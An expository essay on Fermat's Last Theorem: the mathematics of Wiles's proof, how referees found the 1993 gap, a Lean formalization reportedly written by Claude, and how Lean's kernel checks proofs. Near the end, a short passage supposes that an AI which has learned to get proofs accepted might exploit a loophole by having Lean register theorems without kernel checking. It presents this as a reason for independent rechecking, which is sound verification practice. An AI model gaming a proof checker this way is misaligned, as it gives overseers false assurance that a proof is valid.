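# Machine-checked verification and human refereeing of Fermat's Last Theorem: what Claude's Lean proof adds to Wiles's

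## Fermat's Last Theorem, its proof and the Lean version

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. When $n$ is 2 there are solutions, such as $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer and amateur mathematician, wrote the claim around 1637 in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, adding that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too narrow to hold. Mathematicians now think he had no valid proof. Andrew Wiles published the first valid proof in 1995, with one essential step done jointly with Richard Taylor, and number theorists accept it. In August 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

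Mathematicians proved special cases long before Wiles. Andrew Sutherland lists them in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022), lecture notes for an MIT course on elliptic curves. Fermat proved the case $n = 4$, and Euler proved $n = 3$ in 1753, with a fixable error. In 1847 Kummer proved the theorem for a large class of exponents, the "regular" primes, which left only the primes 37, 59 and 67 open below 100. By 1993 computers had confirmed the theorem for every exponent under four million. None of this work settled the general case or used elliptic curves, on which all known general proofs depend.

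### Elliptic curves, modular forms and Galois representations

Here, an elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation $y^2 = f(x)$, where $f$ is a cubic polynomial with rational coefficients and three distinct roots, together with one extra point "at infinity". Points on the curve can be added. The straight line through two points meets the curve in a third, and reflecting that third point in the $x$-axis gives their sum. The point at infinity is the zero for this addition.

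The same equation has finitely many solutions modulo a prime $\ell$. Number theorists write $N_\ell$ for the number of solutions and record the difference $a_\ell = \ell - N_\ell$. Darmon (2007), in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, computes these differences for the curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2$ (a change of variable puts it in the form above). Modulo 2, all four possible pairs $(x, y)$ are solutions, so $a_2 = 2 - 4 = -2$. For the primes 3, 5, 7 and 13, the differences are $-1$, 1, $-2$ and 4.

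Modular forms come from a different part of mathematics. They are functions on the upper half of the complex plane with a great deal of symmetry. Those in Wiles's proof have "weight 2", which means that

$$f\left(\frac{rz+s}{tz+u}\right) = (tz+u)^2 f(z)$$

for all whole numbers $r, s, t, u$ with $ru - st = 1$ and $t$ divisible by a fixed number $N$, the form's level. One can write such a function as a series in powers of $q = e^{2\pi i z}$. The proof needs only cusp forms, which satisfy a further condition at the boundary of the half-plane that removes the constant term. At level 11 there is exactly one, up to scaling, and its series begins

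$$q - 2q^2 - q^3 + 2q^4 + q^5 + 2q^6 - 2q^7 - \cdots$$

The coefficients at 2, 3, 5 and 7 equal the numbers obtained by counting points on Darmon's curve. They also agree at every other prime except 11; at 10,007, for example, both are 18. An elliptic curve is modular if its point counts match the coefficients of a modular form in this way. The level of the matching form is the curve's conductor, a whole number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates (here just 11).

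The third notion, the Galois representation, lets one compare curves with forms. For each prime $p$, an elliptic curve has $p^2$ points with algebraic coordinates for which adding $p$ copies of the point gives zero. These points form a two-dimensional space over the integers modulo $p$. The absolute Galois group consists of all the rearrangements of the algebraic numbers that respect addition and multiplication. Each rearrangement permutes the $p^2$ points in a way described by a $2 \times 2$ matrix of integers modulo $p$. This assignment of matrices is the curve's mod $p$ representation. It is reducible if some line in the space stays in place under every rearrangement, and irreducible otherwise. For nearly every prime $\ell$, the diagonal entries of a particular matrix add up to $a_\ell$ modulo $p$. Modular forms also have Galois representations, with the form's coefficients in the same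 role, so a curve and a form match when their matrices match.

### From a counterexample to a contradiction

It is enough to prove the theorem for prime exponents from 5 upwards. If $n = kp$ for an odd prime $p$, then a solution for $n$ gives a solution for $p$, since $(a^k)^p + (b^k)^p = (c^k)^p$. If $n$ has no odd prime factor, then 4 divides it, and Fermat's proof for fourth powers applies. Euler proved the case of cubes. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* sets out in detail how to then divide out common factors and rearrange signs until no two of $a$, $b$, $c$ share a factor, $b$ is even and $a$ leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.

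From a solution like that one builds the Frey curve,

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Yves Hellegouarch studied this curve in his 1972 thesis, and in 1984 Gerhard Frey suggested that it could not be modular. Its conductor and minimal discriminant are an unusual combination. The conductor contains each prime factor of $abc$ exactly once. A curve whose conductor has no repeated prime factor is semistable, and Wiles needed only curves of that kind. The minimal discriminant has the same prime factors but measures how severely the curve degenerates at each. It is $2^{-8}(abc)^{2p}$, so every odd prime occurs in it to a power divisible by $p$. As Faltings (1995) explains in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles*, the $p^2$ points therefore behave as if the curve had no bad primes above 2.

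Barry Mazur's work in the 1970s shows that the Frey curve's mod $p$ representation is irreducible. If it were reducible, the curve would have a subgroup of $p$ points that every rearrangement preserves. Mazur proved that an elliptic curve over the rationals has at most 16 rational points of finite order, which, with a little more work, rules out such a subgroup.

The hardest part by far is showing that the Frey curve, if it existed, would be modular. Wiles proved this for every semistable curve. Karl Rubin, whose review of Wiles's paper appears on the course page *Math 252*, divides the argument into two steps. The first is to show, for some convenient prime, that the representation modulo that prime comes from a modular form. The second is to show that modularity modulo the prime implies that the curve itself is modular.

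The convenient prime is 3, because Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had already proved that an elliptic curve's mod 3 representation is modular whenever it is irreducible. Their theorem depends on the group of invertible $2 \times 2$ matrices modulo 3 being solvable, meaning that it can be built in stages from commutative groups. The corresponding group is not solvable for any larger prime, and Darmon calls the case of 3 a fortuitous accident of group theory.

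Agreement modulo 3 fixes only the remainder of each $a_\ell$ on division by 3. The second step, modularity lifting, extends the agreement to 9, 27, 81 and all higher powers of 3. Wiles treated all the possible extensions, or lifts, together. A ring $R$ describes every lift of the mod 3 representation that shares certain known properties of the curve's own lift. A second ring, $T$, describes those among them that come from modular forms, so there is a map from $R$ onto $T$. If this map is an isomorphism, written "$R = T$", then every lift that $R$ describes is modular, and so is the curve. The gap in Wiles's 1993 version was in this step, and he and Taylor found a way around it in 1994.

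In the remaining case, the mod 3 representation is reducible and Langlands–Tunnell does not apply, so Wiles switched to the prime 5. A semistable curve cannot have reducible representations at both 3 and 5, because it would then correspond to a rational point on the curve $X_0(15)$. That curve has only eight rational points; four correspond to no elliptic curve, and the other four to families with no semistable member. The mod 5 representation is therefore irreducible. Wiles then showed that some second semistable curve has the same mod 5 representation and an irreducible mod 3 representation. The argument at 3 shows that this second curve is modular, so the shared mod 5 representation is modular, and lifting from 5 shows that the original curve is modular.

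Kenneth Ribet had supplied the last piece of the argument in 1986, before Wiles began to publish on the problem. His level-lowering theorem applies to a modular elliptic curve whose mod $p$ representation is irreducible. It removes from the level every prime that divides the conductor exactly once and whose exponent in the minimal discriminant is divisible by $p$. For the Frey curve, this removes all the odd primes and leaves level 2. The curve's mod $p$ representation would therefore have to match that of a nonzero weight 2 cusp form of level 2. No such form exists, because the dimension of the space of these forms equals the genus (the number of holes) of the surface $X_0(2)$, which is 0. The Frey curve therefore cannot exist, so there is no counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

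### The Lean version

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof in a language so exact that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Lean is one of several proof assistants. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a small central part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each finished proof is valid. A formal proof has to include the obvious steps that a proof for human readers leaves out, and instead of citing any earlier paper, it can cite only results that somebody has already formalized. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives an earlier example, the verification of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Lean users draw on the formalized results in Mathlib, a community library that holds most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several master's courses, according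 to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*. Mathlib includes the definitions of elliptic curves and modular forms, but it is far from containing the results of Ribet or Wiles. Formalization by an AI system is usually called autoformalization.

Claude's run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026. A team of Claude agents stated and proved the parts of the theorem on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. The platform marked the whole theorem proved on the evening of 17 August. Anthropic released the proof on 4 September with an announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), and a longer timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

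The proof follows the classical route described above, in the form that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor gave it in a 1995 exposition. M. Ram Murty, reviewing that text for MathSciNet, put it at 150 pages and recommended it for serious graduate study. Claude's proof departs from this route for small exponents. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who examined the code, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that Claude's version of Mazur's step covers only $p \geq 17$. An earlier Lean proof covers the smaller exponents, because it handles all odd regular primes and the first irregular prime is 37.

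Published figures for the size of the proof vary slightly. The final theorem uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, which the announcement rounds to 29,500. The agents proved about 30,300 in all, but the finished proof did not need the rest. Neither number includes about 533,000 minor lemmas local to individual proof files. Anthropic puts the length of the code at about 13 million lines, Buzzard at over 13.4 million, and an assessment that Claude wrote two weeks after the run at 13.5 million. These differences are probably due to rounding, since a true count slightly below 13.5 million would fit all three. The lower figure of 10.5 million excludes generated boilerplate. By any of the three full counts, the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, though Claude's assessment notes that the two are built differently and that the extra length does not mean more mathematics.

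### The Imperial College project

Buzzard had reason to look closely, because he was already formalizing the same theorem. The EPSRC, a British public research funder, gave him £1 million for a project at Imperial that runs from October 2024 to September 2029. In those five years, the team planned to show in Lean that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results published by the end of 1989, such as Mazur's bound on rational points. It would assume those results for the time being, so the proof would not yet be complete.

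Buzzard's project also takes a different route from Claude's proof. Taylor planned the route in discussion with Buzzard, and it uses three decades of refinements to the Taylor–Wiles method. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* says one could call it a "21st century proof". It avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem. Besides the reduction, Buzzard promised to contribute the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce an online document in which people can explore the modern proof. He regards both as still to be done, and doubts that Anthropic will do the second. Claude's proof includes 106 files adapted from code in his project's Imperial repository and in the earlier work on regular primes.

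Buzzard did not expect the Lean proof to teach him anything about whether the theorem is true. He had said publicly that he was 99.9% sure the existing proof was right, and he wrote on Xena that most number theorists were 100% sure. In his view, Claude's work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically.

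## How human referees checked Wiles's proof

In January 1993, before announcing his proof, Wiles told Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, that he thought he could prove that elliptic curves are modular. To go through the argument with Katz without revealing its purpose, Wiles presented it as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students didn't know what the calculations were for and stopped coming within a few weeks, leaving Katz as the only audience. Katz describes this in the PBS television documentary *The Proof* (1997). They found no errors during the lectures, although the argument contained a serious one that Katz says they both missed.

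Wiles announced his proof in three lectures at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993. Experts took it seriously at once, which was unusual for a claimed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A German prize for the theorem had drawn 621 attempts in its first year, 1908, all of them wrong. But much of Wiles's audience knew the work he was building on. Within hours of the last lecture, Ribet (1993) sent an e-mail to Berkeley, *announcement of Taniyama conjecture*, which named Mazur, Hida, Flach and Kolyvagin among the people whose results and techniques Wiles had borrowed. Three lectures could only outline such a long argument, so checking it required the manuscript.

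### Who read the manuscript

Wiles submitted about 200 pages to *Inventiones Mathematicae*. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, the editor divided them among six reviewers. East Tennessee State University's *Supplement. Fermat's Last Theorem*, course notes based on Simon Singh's book about the theorem, adds that the manuscript had six sections, each with its own referee. The number six probably goes back to Singh, since neither Wiles nor Katz, one of the referees, gives a number in his own account. Katz worked with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Richard Taylor was another referee, according to Singh (1997) in *The extraordinary story of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

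Katz spent all of July and August 1993 reading his part of the proof line by line. About once a day, sometimes twice, he e-mailed Wiles to say that a line seemed wrong or that he could not follow it, and Wiles replied with an explanation or a small fix. Wiles had expected little more than trivial errors, and for most of the summer those were all Katz found.

In late August Katz asked about a step in the third section. Wiles faxed an answer, but Katz did not think it dealt with the question and e-mailed again. A second fax did not satisfy him either. Katz was asking for a justification of the step, and nothing in his account suggests that he had found a false statement by then. By the end of September Wiles understood that he had no valid justification. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) credits the questions from Katz and Illusie with leading him to the problem.

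Very few other people could have found the problem, because Wiles did not release the manuscript. The Mathematical Association of America's review of Mozzochi's *The Fermat Diary*, a book on the episode, mentions researchers who felt that he waited too long to circulate even the correct part. The referees had copies but were careful not to use them in their lectures. Wiles eventually told other mathematicians about the problem by e-mail. He remembers sending it in late November, but *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994) dates the message to early December and quotes it, so the December date is probably more accurate.

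### The gap

The error was in the modularity lifting step, where Wiles had to show that the rings $R$ and $T$ are equal, so that every lift described by $R$ comes from a modular form. He had found a way to test this equality by comparing two numbers.

One starts from a single lift that is known to come from a modular form $f$. The first number is the size of a finite group, the Selmer group $S$, which measures how much freedom there is to deform that lift within the family that $R$ describes. The second is the size of $\mathbb{Z}_3/\eta$. Here $\mathbb{Z}_3$ is the ring of 3-adic integers, and $\eta$ is an element of it that measures the congruences between $f$ and the other modular forms in $T$. As Faltings explains, it is always true that

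$$\#S \;\geq\; \#(\mathbb{Z}_3/\eta),$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $R = T$ and this ring is a "complete intersection", meaning that one can define it with no more equations than variables. Wiles therefore needed an upper bound: the Selmer group could be no larger than $\mathbb{Z}_3/\eta$.

In August 1991 Wiles learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach that seemed to be exactly what he needed. Flach had proved that multiplying any element of the Selmer group by $\eta$ gives zero, but this does not bound the group's size tightly enough. Suppose $\eta = 9$, so that the second number is 9. Multiplying any element of a cyclic group of 9 elements by 9 gives zero, but the same is true for a product of two such groups, which has 81 elements, and a product of three, which has 729. Only the single cyclic group makes the two numbers equal.

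To get from Flach's result to the exact size, Wiles tried to build an Euler system, a tool invented by Victor Kolyvagin. An Euler system is a large family of compatible cohomology classes attached to more and more auxiliary primes, and each new level constrains the Selmer group further. Flach's construction looked like the first level. By the autumn of 1992 Wiles believed he had the rest, but the higher levels did not exist in the form he needed, and neither he nor anyone else could construct them.

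The difference between killing a group and counting its elements is easy to state, but it was much harder to see that this construction failed to count them. Wiles told Singh that even a mathematician would need to study that part of the manuscript for two or three months to understand the error.

Most of the proof was still sound, including the numerical test and the switch from 3 to 5. Even without the missing bound, Wiles's methods proved modularity for infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves, where earlier work had covered only finitely many. This was a substantial theorem, but it didn't help prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody can choose the Frey curve and the proof therefore has to cover every semistable curve.

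### The repair

Wiles spent the autumn of 1993 trying modifications of the Euler system, with Katz as a critical listener. Taylor, his former student, joined him in January 1994. They made no progress with the Euler system, and in the spring they began a different argument that used the prime 2. By the end of August they were stuck on that too. Taylor was still not convinced that the Euler system was beyond repair, so Wiles went back to it in September, mainly to write down precisely what was blocking it. On 19 September he saw that an approach he had dropped in 1991 would work instead.

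The older approach enlarges both rings until a comparison becomes easy, and then shrinks them back. In Faltings's account it goes roughly as follows, where $r$ is the number of variables needed to describe $R$:

1. Choose $r$ auxiliary primes, each of which leaves remainder 1 on division by $3^n$.
2. Allow the lifts to behave badly at these primes as well. This replaces $R$ and $T$ by larger rings $R_1$ and $T_1$, on which the group $G = (\mathbb{Z}/3^n)^r$ acts.
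3. Show that $T_1$ is free over the group ring $\mathbb{Z}_3[G]$, which roughly means that it is as large as the action of $G$ allows. The ring $R_1$ maps onto $T_1$ but still needs only $r$ variables.
4. Let $n$ grow. In the limit $\mathbb{Z}_3[G]$ becomes a power series ring in $r$ variables. A ring with only $r$ variables cannot map onto something that large if there are any equations between its variables. So $R_1$ and $T_1$ both become power series rings, and they are equal.
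5. Set the $r$ generators of $G$ equal to 1. This turns $R_1$ back into $R$ and $T_1$ back into $T$, so $R = T$. The ring has $r$ variables and $r$ equations, which makes it a complete intersection.

This settles the "minimal" case, in which the lifts have no bad primes beyond those already visible modulo 3. The other cases require tracking how both sides of the inequality grow as bad primes are added. The left side's growth has an upper bound, and the right side's growth has a lower bound, due to Ribet and Ihara. These bounds are equal, so the two sides remain equal.

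In 1991, Wiles had no way to carry out the limit in step 4. Ehud de Shalit told him about the relevant result for primes with remainder 1 in June 1993, at the Cambridge conference where Wiles announced the flawed proof. Wiles did not see its use for 15 months because he still believed in the Euler system. In February 1994, Henri Darmon encouraged him to lecture on part of the old approach. Wiles writes that he paid no attention at the time, although while preparing the lecture he switched, almost without noticing, to the kind of auxiliary prime that the repair needed.

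Faltings says that the new argument circumvents the gap rather than closing it. The published proof uses no Euler system. This matters for how much to trust the result, because a patched Euler system would have kept the part of the proof where Wiles and his closest reader had already missed the gap.

Wiles and Taylor spent a few days going over the details. On 25 October 1994, Rubin (1994) announced in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* that they had released two manuscripts, a long one by Wiles and a short one by both of them that supplied the missing step. A few people had already had versions, some for a few weeks. Rubin thought it wise to stay cautious for a little longer but saw reason for optimism, partly because the new argument was significantly shorter and simpler. Faltings had already simplified it further, and an appendix to the joint paper explains his improvement. The *Annals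 of Mathematics* published both papers in May 1995, with Wiles's running to 109 pages and the joint one to 20.

### What referees read and what they take on trust

A referee tells the editor whether a paper is correct and worth publishing. For a long proof, this means following the ideas, testing the places that look weak, and asking the author about anything that does not make sense. Katz went further than most referees. Few papers get two months of an expert's undivided time, and most have one or two referees.

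Research papers leave out many steps, so even a referee who reads every line does not see the whole argument. Wiles's published introduction and first chapter have plenty of examples. The existence of the ring $R$ was already in the literature for some types of lift, and for the others he writes that the proof needs only "minor modifications" of an argument by Mazur. Langlands and Tunnell had proved their theorem for representations by matrices of complex numbers, and Wiles calls the versions he needs "straightforward deductions" from it. A referee who knows the field will judge whether a remark like this is plausible, perhaps sketch the argument, and move on. Writing out every case would be unusual. The standard is that a competent expert could fill in the missing steps, and referees mostly rely on their own sense of what such an expert could do.

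Referees also take cited theorems on trust. They check that the author states a theorem correctly and that its conditions hold, but they do not prove it again. Wiles's proof relies heavily on earlier work, and these are only some of the main debts:

| Earlier work | Result | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Langlands, Tunnell | Modularity of irreducible mod 3 representations | Starting point for lifting at the prime 3 |
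| Ribet | Level lowering | Contradiction at level 2; with related work, also the minimal case of lifting |
| Mazur | Bound on rational points of finite order | Irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod $p$ representation |
| Mazur, Ramakrishna | Theory of deformations of Galois representations | Existence of the ring $R$ |
| Mazur and later authors | A duality property of $T$ (it is "Gorenstein") | Definition of $\eta$ |
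| Eichler, Shimura | Galois representations of weight 2 modular forms | Comparison of curves with forms |
| Poitou, Tate | Duality theorems in Galois cohomology | Estimates for Selmer groups |

A mistake in any of these could have undermined the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem even if every referee had read Wiles's manuscript carefully. Most of the results had been refereed separately, and some were decades old and had many users. Others were recent, such as the part that Wiles's student Ravi Ramakrishna finished only in the autumn of 1991.

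Dividing the manuscript among specialists was sensible, but it made it easier to miss a mismatch between what one section proves and what another uses. If the accounts of six sections and six referees are right, a referee might have been responsible for checking one section while assuming the results of the other five.

Refereeing also leaves little for anyone else to inspect. The editor gets a recommendation and the author gets corrections, but journals usually keep the reports confidential. Later readers cannot tell which steps a referee worked through and which seemed fine at a glance. The public knows so much about this case only because Katz and Wiles talked about it.

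One case cannot show how often refereeing catches errors, but here it did catch the only serious error anyone has found, and it did so before publication. Katz, the referee who caught it, had sat through a course on the same material a few months earlier and noticed nothing. I suspect most readers of the story conclude that the format made the difference, because Katz could spend as long as he liked on a written line, which he could not do in a lecture.

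### Checking after publication

Number theorists started to rework the proof almost immediately. Boston University held an instructional conference on it on 9–18 August 1995, three months after publication, and Springer published the resulting volume in 1997. A reading list on the University at Albany's page for its *Everyone Seminar, October 1993* (1993) also includes the proceedings of a December 1993 conference in Hong Kong, held when the gap in the proof was still open, and the long exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The MathSciNet entry for that exposition covers both the original and a corrected and updated second printing.

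Exposition tests a proof differently from refereeing, because a lecturer has to explain exactly how a step modifies a known result, and answer questions about it, where a referee can simply accept that the modification is minor. Expositors also look for shorter arguments, which leave less room for error. For example, Hendrik Lenstra found that Wiles's numerical test works for a wider class of rings, which could simplify part of the second chapter.

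The proof faced a stronger test when mathematicians needed its method for new theorems. Wiles had proved modularity only for semistable curves. In 1999, as Darmon reported, Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor announced a proof for all elliptic curves over the rationals, which they published in 2001. They had to make the lifting argument work under weaker conditions, which required understanding what each original condition did, so citing Wiles's theorem was not enough. This work would have had a good chance of exposing a hidden error in the argument.

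These four checkers were not fully independent, though. Taylor had co-written the repair, Diamond had helped Wiles prepare the final version of his paper, and Wiles also thanks Conrad for comments. Many later users of the method had no part in the original work, which makes their use of it more reassuring. Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger used methods developed from it to prove a conjecture of Jean-Pierre Serre, in papers published in 2009. Serre had conjectured that every irreducible mod $p$ representation of a certain kind comes from a modular form, and had predicted the form's level. Applied to the Frey curve, his conjecture gives the impossible form of level 2 directly, so there is no need to show first that the curve is modular.

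This second route to Fermat's Last Theorem is related to the first. In his handbook chapter *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the philosopher Colin McLarty (2024) describes the geometric approach through elliptic curves and modular forms as the only proof strategy yet known. All the later proofs depend on some form of modularity lifting, so they would all fail if the basic idea of lifting were wrong. An error in one lemma of the 1995 papers would be much less serious, because later authors have usually replaced or generalized the lemma.

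I think this use did more than the referees' report to make the theorem secure.

A handful of referees read the manuscript once, over one summer, and some may have read only part of it. Since 1995 a whole research field has used the lifting argument, and its members had reason to notice if it failed because their own theorems would have failed too. The Euler system of 1993 had never been tested this way, because only Wiles had tried to use it.

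The lifting argument has had the most scrutiny because mathematicians keep adapting it. A theorem that everyone simply cites can go for years without a careful reader, and Langlands–Tunnell is closer to this case, at least for the many number theorists who use it only as a starting point.

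## How Lean's kernel checks a proof

A Lean proof is an expression in a programming language, and checking it means working out the expression's type. In most programming languages, types are labels such as "whole number" or "text", which stop a program from multiplying somebody's name by 3. In Lean, mathematical statements are types too, and the proofs of a statement are the terms (expressions) of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a real number $\rho$, which has type $\mathbb{R}$, and a proof $h$ of $\rho < 1$, which has type $\rho < 1$. Lean also has a type `False`, which stands for a contradiction and has no terms if Lean's logic is consistent.

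A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every number $n$ is also a function, which takes $n$ and returns a proof for that $n$. So a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a function that takes positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$, an exponent $n$ greater than 2 and a proof that $a^n + b^n = c^n$, and returns a proof of `False`.

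### From a file to an accepted theorem

Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. A Lean file usually becomes an accepted theorem in four steps:

1. An author writes a statement and a proof. The proof mostly consists of tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. The author can be a person, a search program or, in this case, Claude.
2. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. If the file contains `2 + 2 = 4`, for example, the elaborator has to decide which kind of number the author meant and which addition goes with it. It produces a complete term in a much smaller language.
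3. The kernel receives the theorem's name, its statement and this term, and checks whether the term has the stated type.
4. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its record of everything accepted so far. Later proofs can then cite the theorem by name.

Only the third step decides whether the proof is valid. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, the kernel starts with some simple tests. The name must be new, the statement must really be a type, and every variable must have been introduced somewhere. The kernel then infers the term's type from its parts. The most important rule is the one for applying a function:

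$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad a : A}{f\,a : B}$$

If $f$ has type $A \to B$ and $a$ has type $A$, then $f$ applied to $a$ has type $B$. When $A$ and $B$ are statements, this is the step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B". Similar rules cover building a function and citing an earlier theorem. After the kernel computes the type of the whole term, it compares that type with the statement being proved.

### A proof that P and Q implies Q and P

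Here is a complete theorem in Lean, where `Prop` is the type of all propositions and `∧` means "and":

```lean
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The hypothesis `h` is a proof of P ∧ Q, so `h.left` is a proof of P and `h.right` is a proof of Q. `And.intro` makes a pair from two proofs. After elaboration the term is roughly

```lean
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) => @And.intro Q P h.right h.left
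```

The kernel takes P, Q and `h` as given and infers that `h.right` has type Q and `h.left` has type P. `And.intro Q P` takes a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and `h.right` and `h.left` are those proofs, so the pair has type Q ∧ P. The whole function therefore has the type "for all P and Q, P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

Now suppose the author forgets to swap the two halves and the kernel receives `@And.intro P Q h.left h.right`. This term is well typed, but its type is P ∧ Q and the statement to be proved is Q ∧ P. Both are conjunctions, so the kernel compares their first halves, P and Q. These are different variables with no definitions to unfold, so the kernel rejects the proof. In practice the elaborator would report the mistake earlier, but the kernel would still catch it if a faulty tactic let it through.

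A human reader would probably accept a proof that swaps "P and Q" for "Q and P" without justification, because the two obviously mean the same thing, but the kernel accepts the swap only if a term carries it out.

### A proof that 2 + 2 = 4

The comparison of types is more than a comparison of symbols. Two expressions are definitionally equal if unfolding definitions and computing makes them the same, and the kernel treats such expressions as interchangeable. For simple arithmetic this does all the work:

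```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, shows only that something equals itself. Here it gives 4 = 4, so the kernel must check whether 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal.

Lean defines a natural number as either 0 or the successor $S(n)$ of another natural number $n$, so 2 is $S(S(0))$. Addition follows two rules, $a + 0 = a$ and $a + S(n) = S(a + n)$. Applying them gives

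$$2 + S(S(0)) \;\to\; S(2 + S(0)) \;\to\; S(S(2 + 0)) \;\to\; S(S(2)),$$

which is 4. If the theorem claimed that 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would end up comparing 4 with 5. Removing successors from both sides leaves 0 against $S(0)$, and these are different, so the proof fails.

Counting with successors would be impractical for large numbers, so the kernel carries out 15 operations, including addition and multiplication, directly on ordinary stored numbers. Mario Carneiro (2026) points out in *Lean4Lean* that the official kernel does not check that addition follows the two rules above. To exploit this, someone would have to replace Lean's most basic library, and Lean's developers do not support doing so.

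For complicated expressions, the equality test is the hardest part of the kernel to get right. Its worst-case running time is enormous, so the kernel uses rules of thumb to choose which definition to unfold first. The test can miss an equality that holds, and on some artificial examples it would run forever if no limit were set. In both cases the kernel fails to accept a valid proof, but this cannot make it accept a false theorem.

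### New types and universe levels

The natural numbers are an inductive type, meaning their definition lists the ways to build them. The kernel uses that list to derive the matching principle of reasoning, which for the natural numbers is mathematical induction. "And", "or" and equality are also inductive types, so a careless rule for defining such types could damage the logic itself.

For example, suppose Lean allowed a type `Bad` whose members come from functions that turn members of `Bad` into contradictions:

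```lean
inductive Bad
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

If Lean allowed a type `Bad` whose only constructor, `mk`, takes a function of type `Bad → False`, every member $b$ of `Bad` would contain such a function $f$, and applying $f$ to $b$ would prove `False`. Doing this for any $b$ would define a function $g$ of type `Bad → False`. Then `mk g` would be a member of `Bad`, and applying $g$ to it would prove `False`. To prevent this, the kernel rejects any definition in which a constructor takes a function whose input is the type being defined.

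Universe levels prevent another kind of paradox. Every type in Lean has a type of its own. `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, has type `Type 0`, which has type `Type 1`, and so on. A single type of all types, itself included, would allow a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. The kernel calculates the level of every type and rejects a definition that puts a new type at a level too low for the types it is built from. Propositions are an exception, because a statement about all the types at some level is still a proposition.

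### Why it does not matter who wrote the proof

The kernel checks a proof term regardless of how it was found. A bug in a tactic may make the tactic fail or produce a bad term, but the kernel rejects the bad term. Tactics can therefore be as complicated and unreliable as is convenient. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives an extreme example in Aesop, a library that searches for proofs automatically. Aesop's developers wanted to use a definition that the kernel forbids, so they marked it "unsafe", which keeps it out of proofs. The kernel can still check every proof Aesop finds.

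For the same reason, a clumsy proof establishes a theorem as well as an elegant one. It can take long detours, prove the same lemma twice or contain incorrect comments. These flaws make the code hard to read, but they don't affect whether the theorem follows. A human referee depends much more on the author, as Katz did on Wiles's replies.

The kernel also checks that the parts of a proof fit together. When a proof cites an earlier theorem, it has to supply a term for each of that theorem's hypotheses, and the kernel checks the type of each term. If one part of a long argument proves slightly less than another part needs, the types do not match, and the kernel catches the error. Referees working on separate sections could miss it. Lean would also have exposed the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof. Without a proof of the missing bound on the Selmer group, Wiles could only have left a `sorry`, Lean's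 placeholder for a missing proof, or assumed the bound as an axiom. Either one would appear in the list of axioms that Lean prints for the final theorem.

This assumes that the kernel checked the term. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, and that code can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Lean's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This policy makes sense because an AI that has learned to get proofs accepted might find a loophole without anyone intending it. The remedy is to save the finished terms and check them again with a kernel, separately from the code that produced them.

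### What one still has to trust

Accepting a Lean proof still means trusting several things, which together make up its trusted base:

| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic | The rules could allow a proof of a contradiction |
| The kernel's code, including its fast arithmetic | A soundness bug could let an invalid term through |
| The compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware | A correct kernel could run incorrectly |
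| The axioms | One of them could be false |
| A person's reading of the final statement | The formal statement could mean something else |

The evidence that Lean's logic is consistent is fairly strong. In his 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. He has since found an error in one of the thesis's technical lemmas, though he writes that it does not affect the consistency result. More seriously, the thesis was about Lean 3. Lean 4 added kernel features for speed, and the proof does not directly cover all of them.

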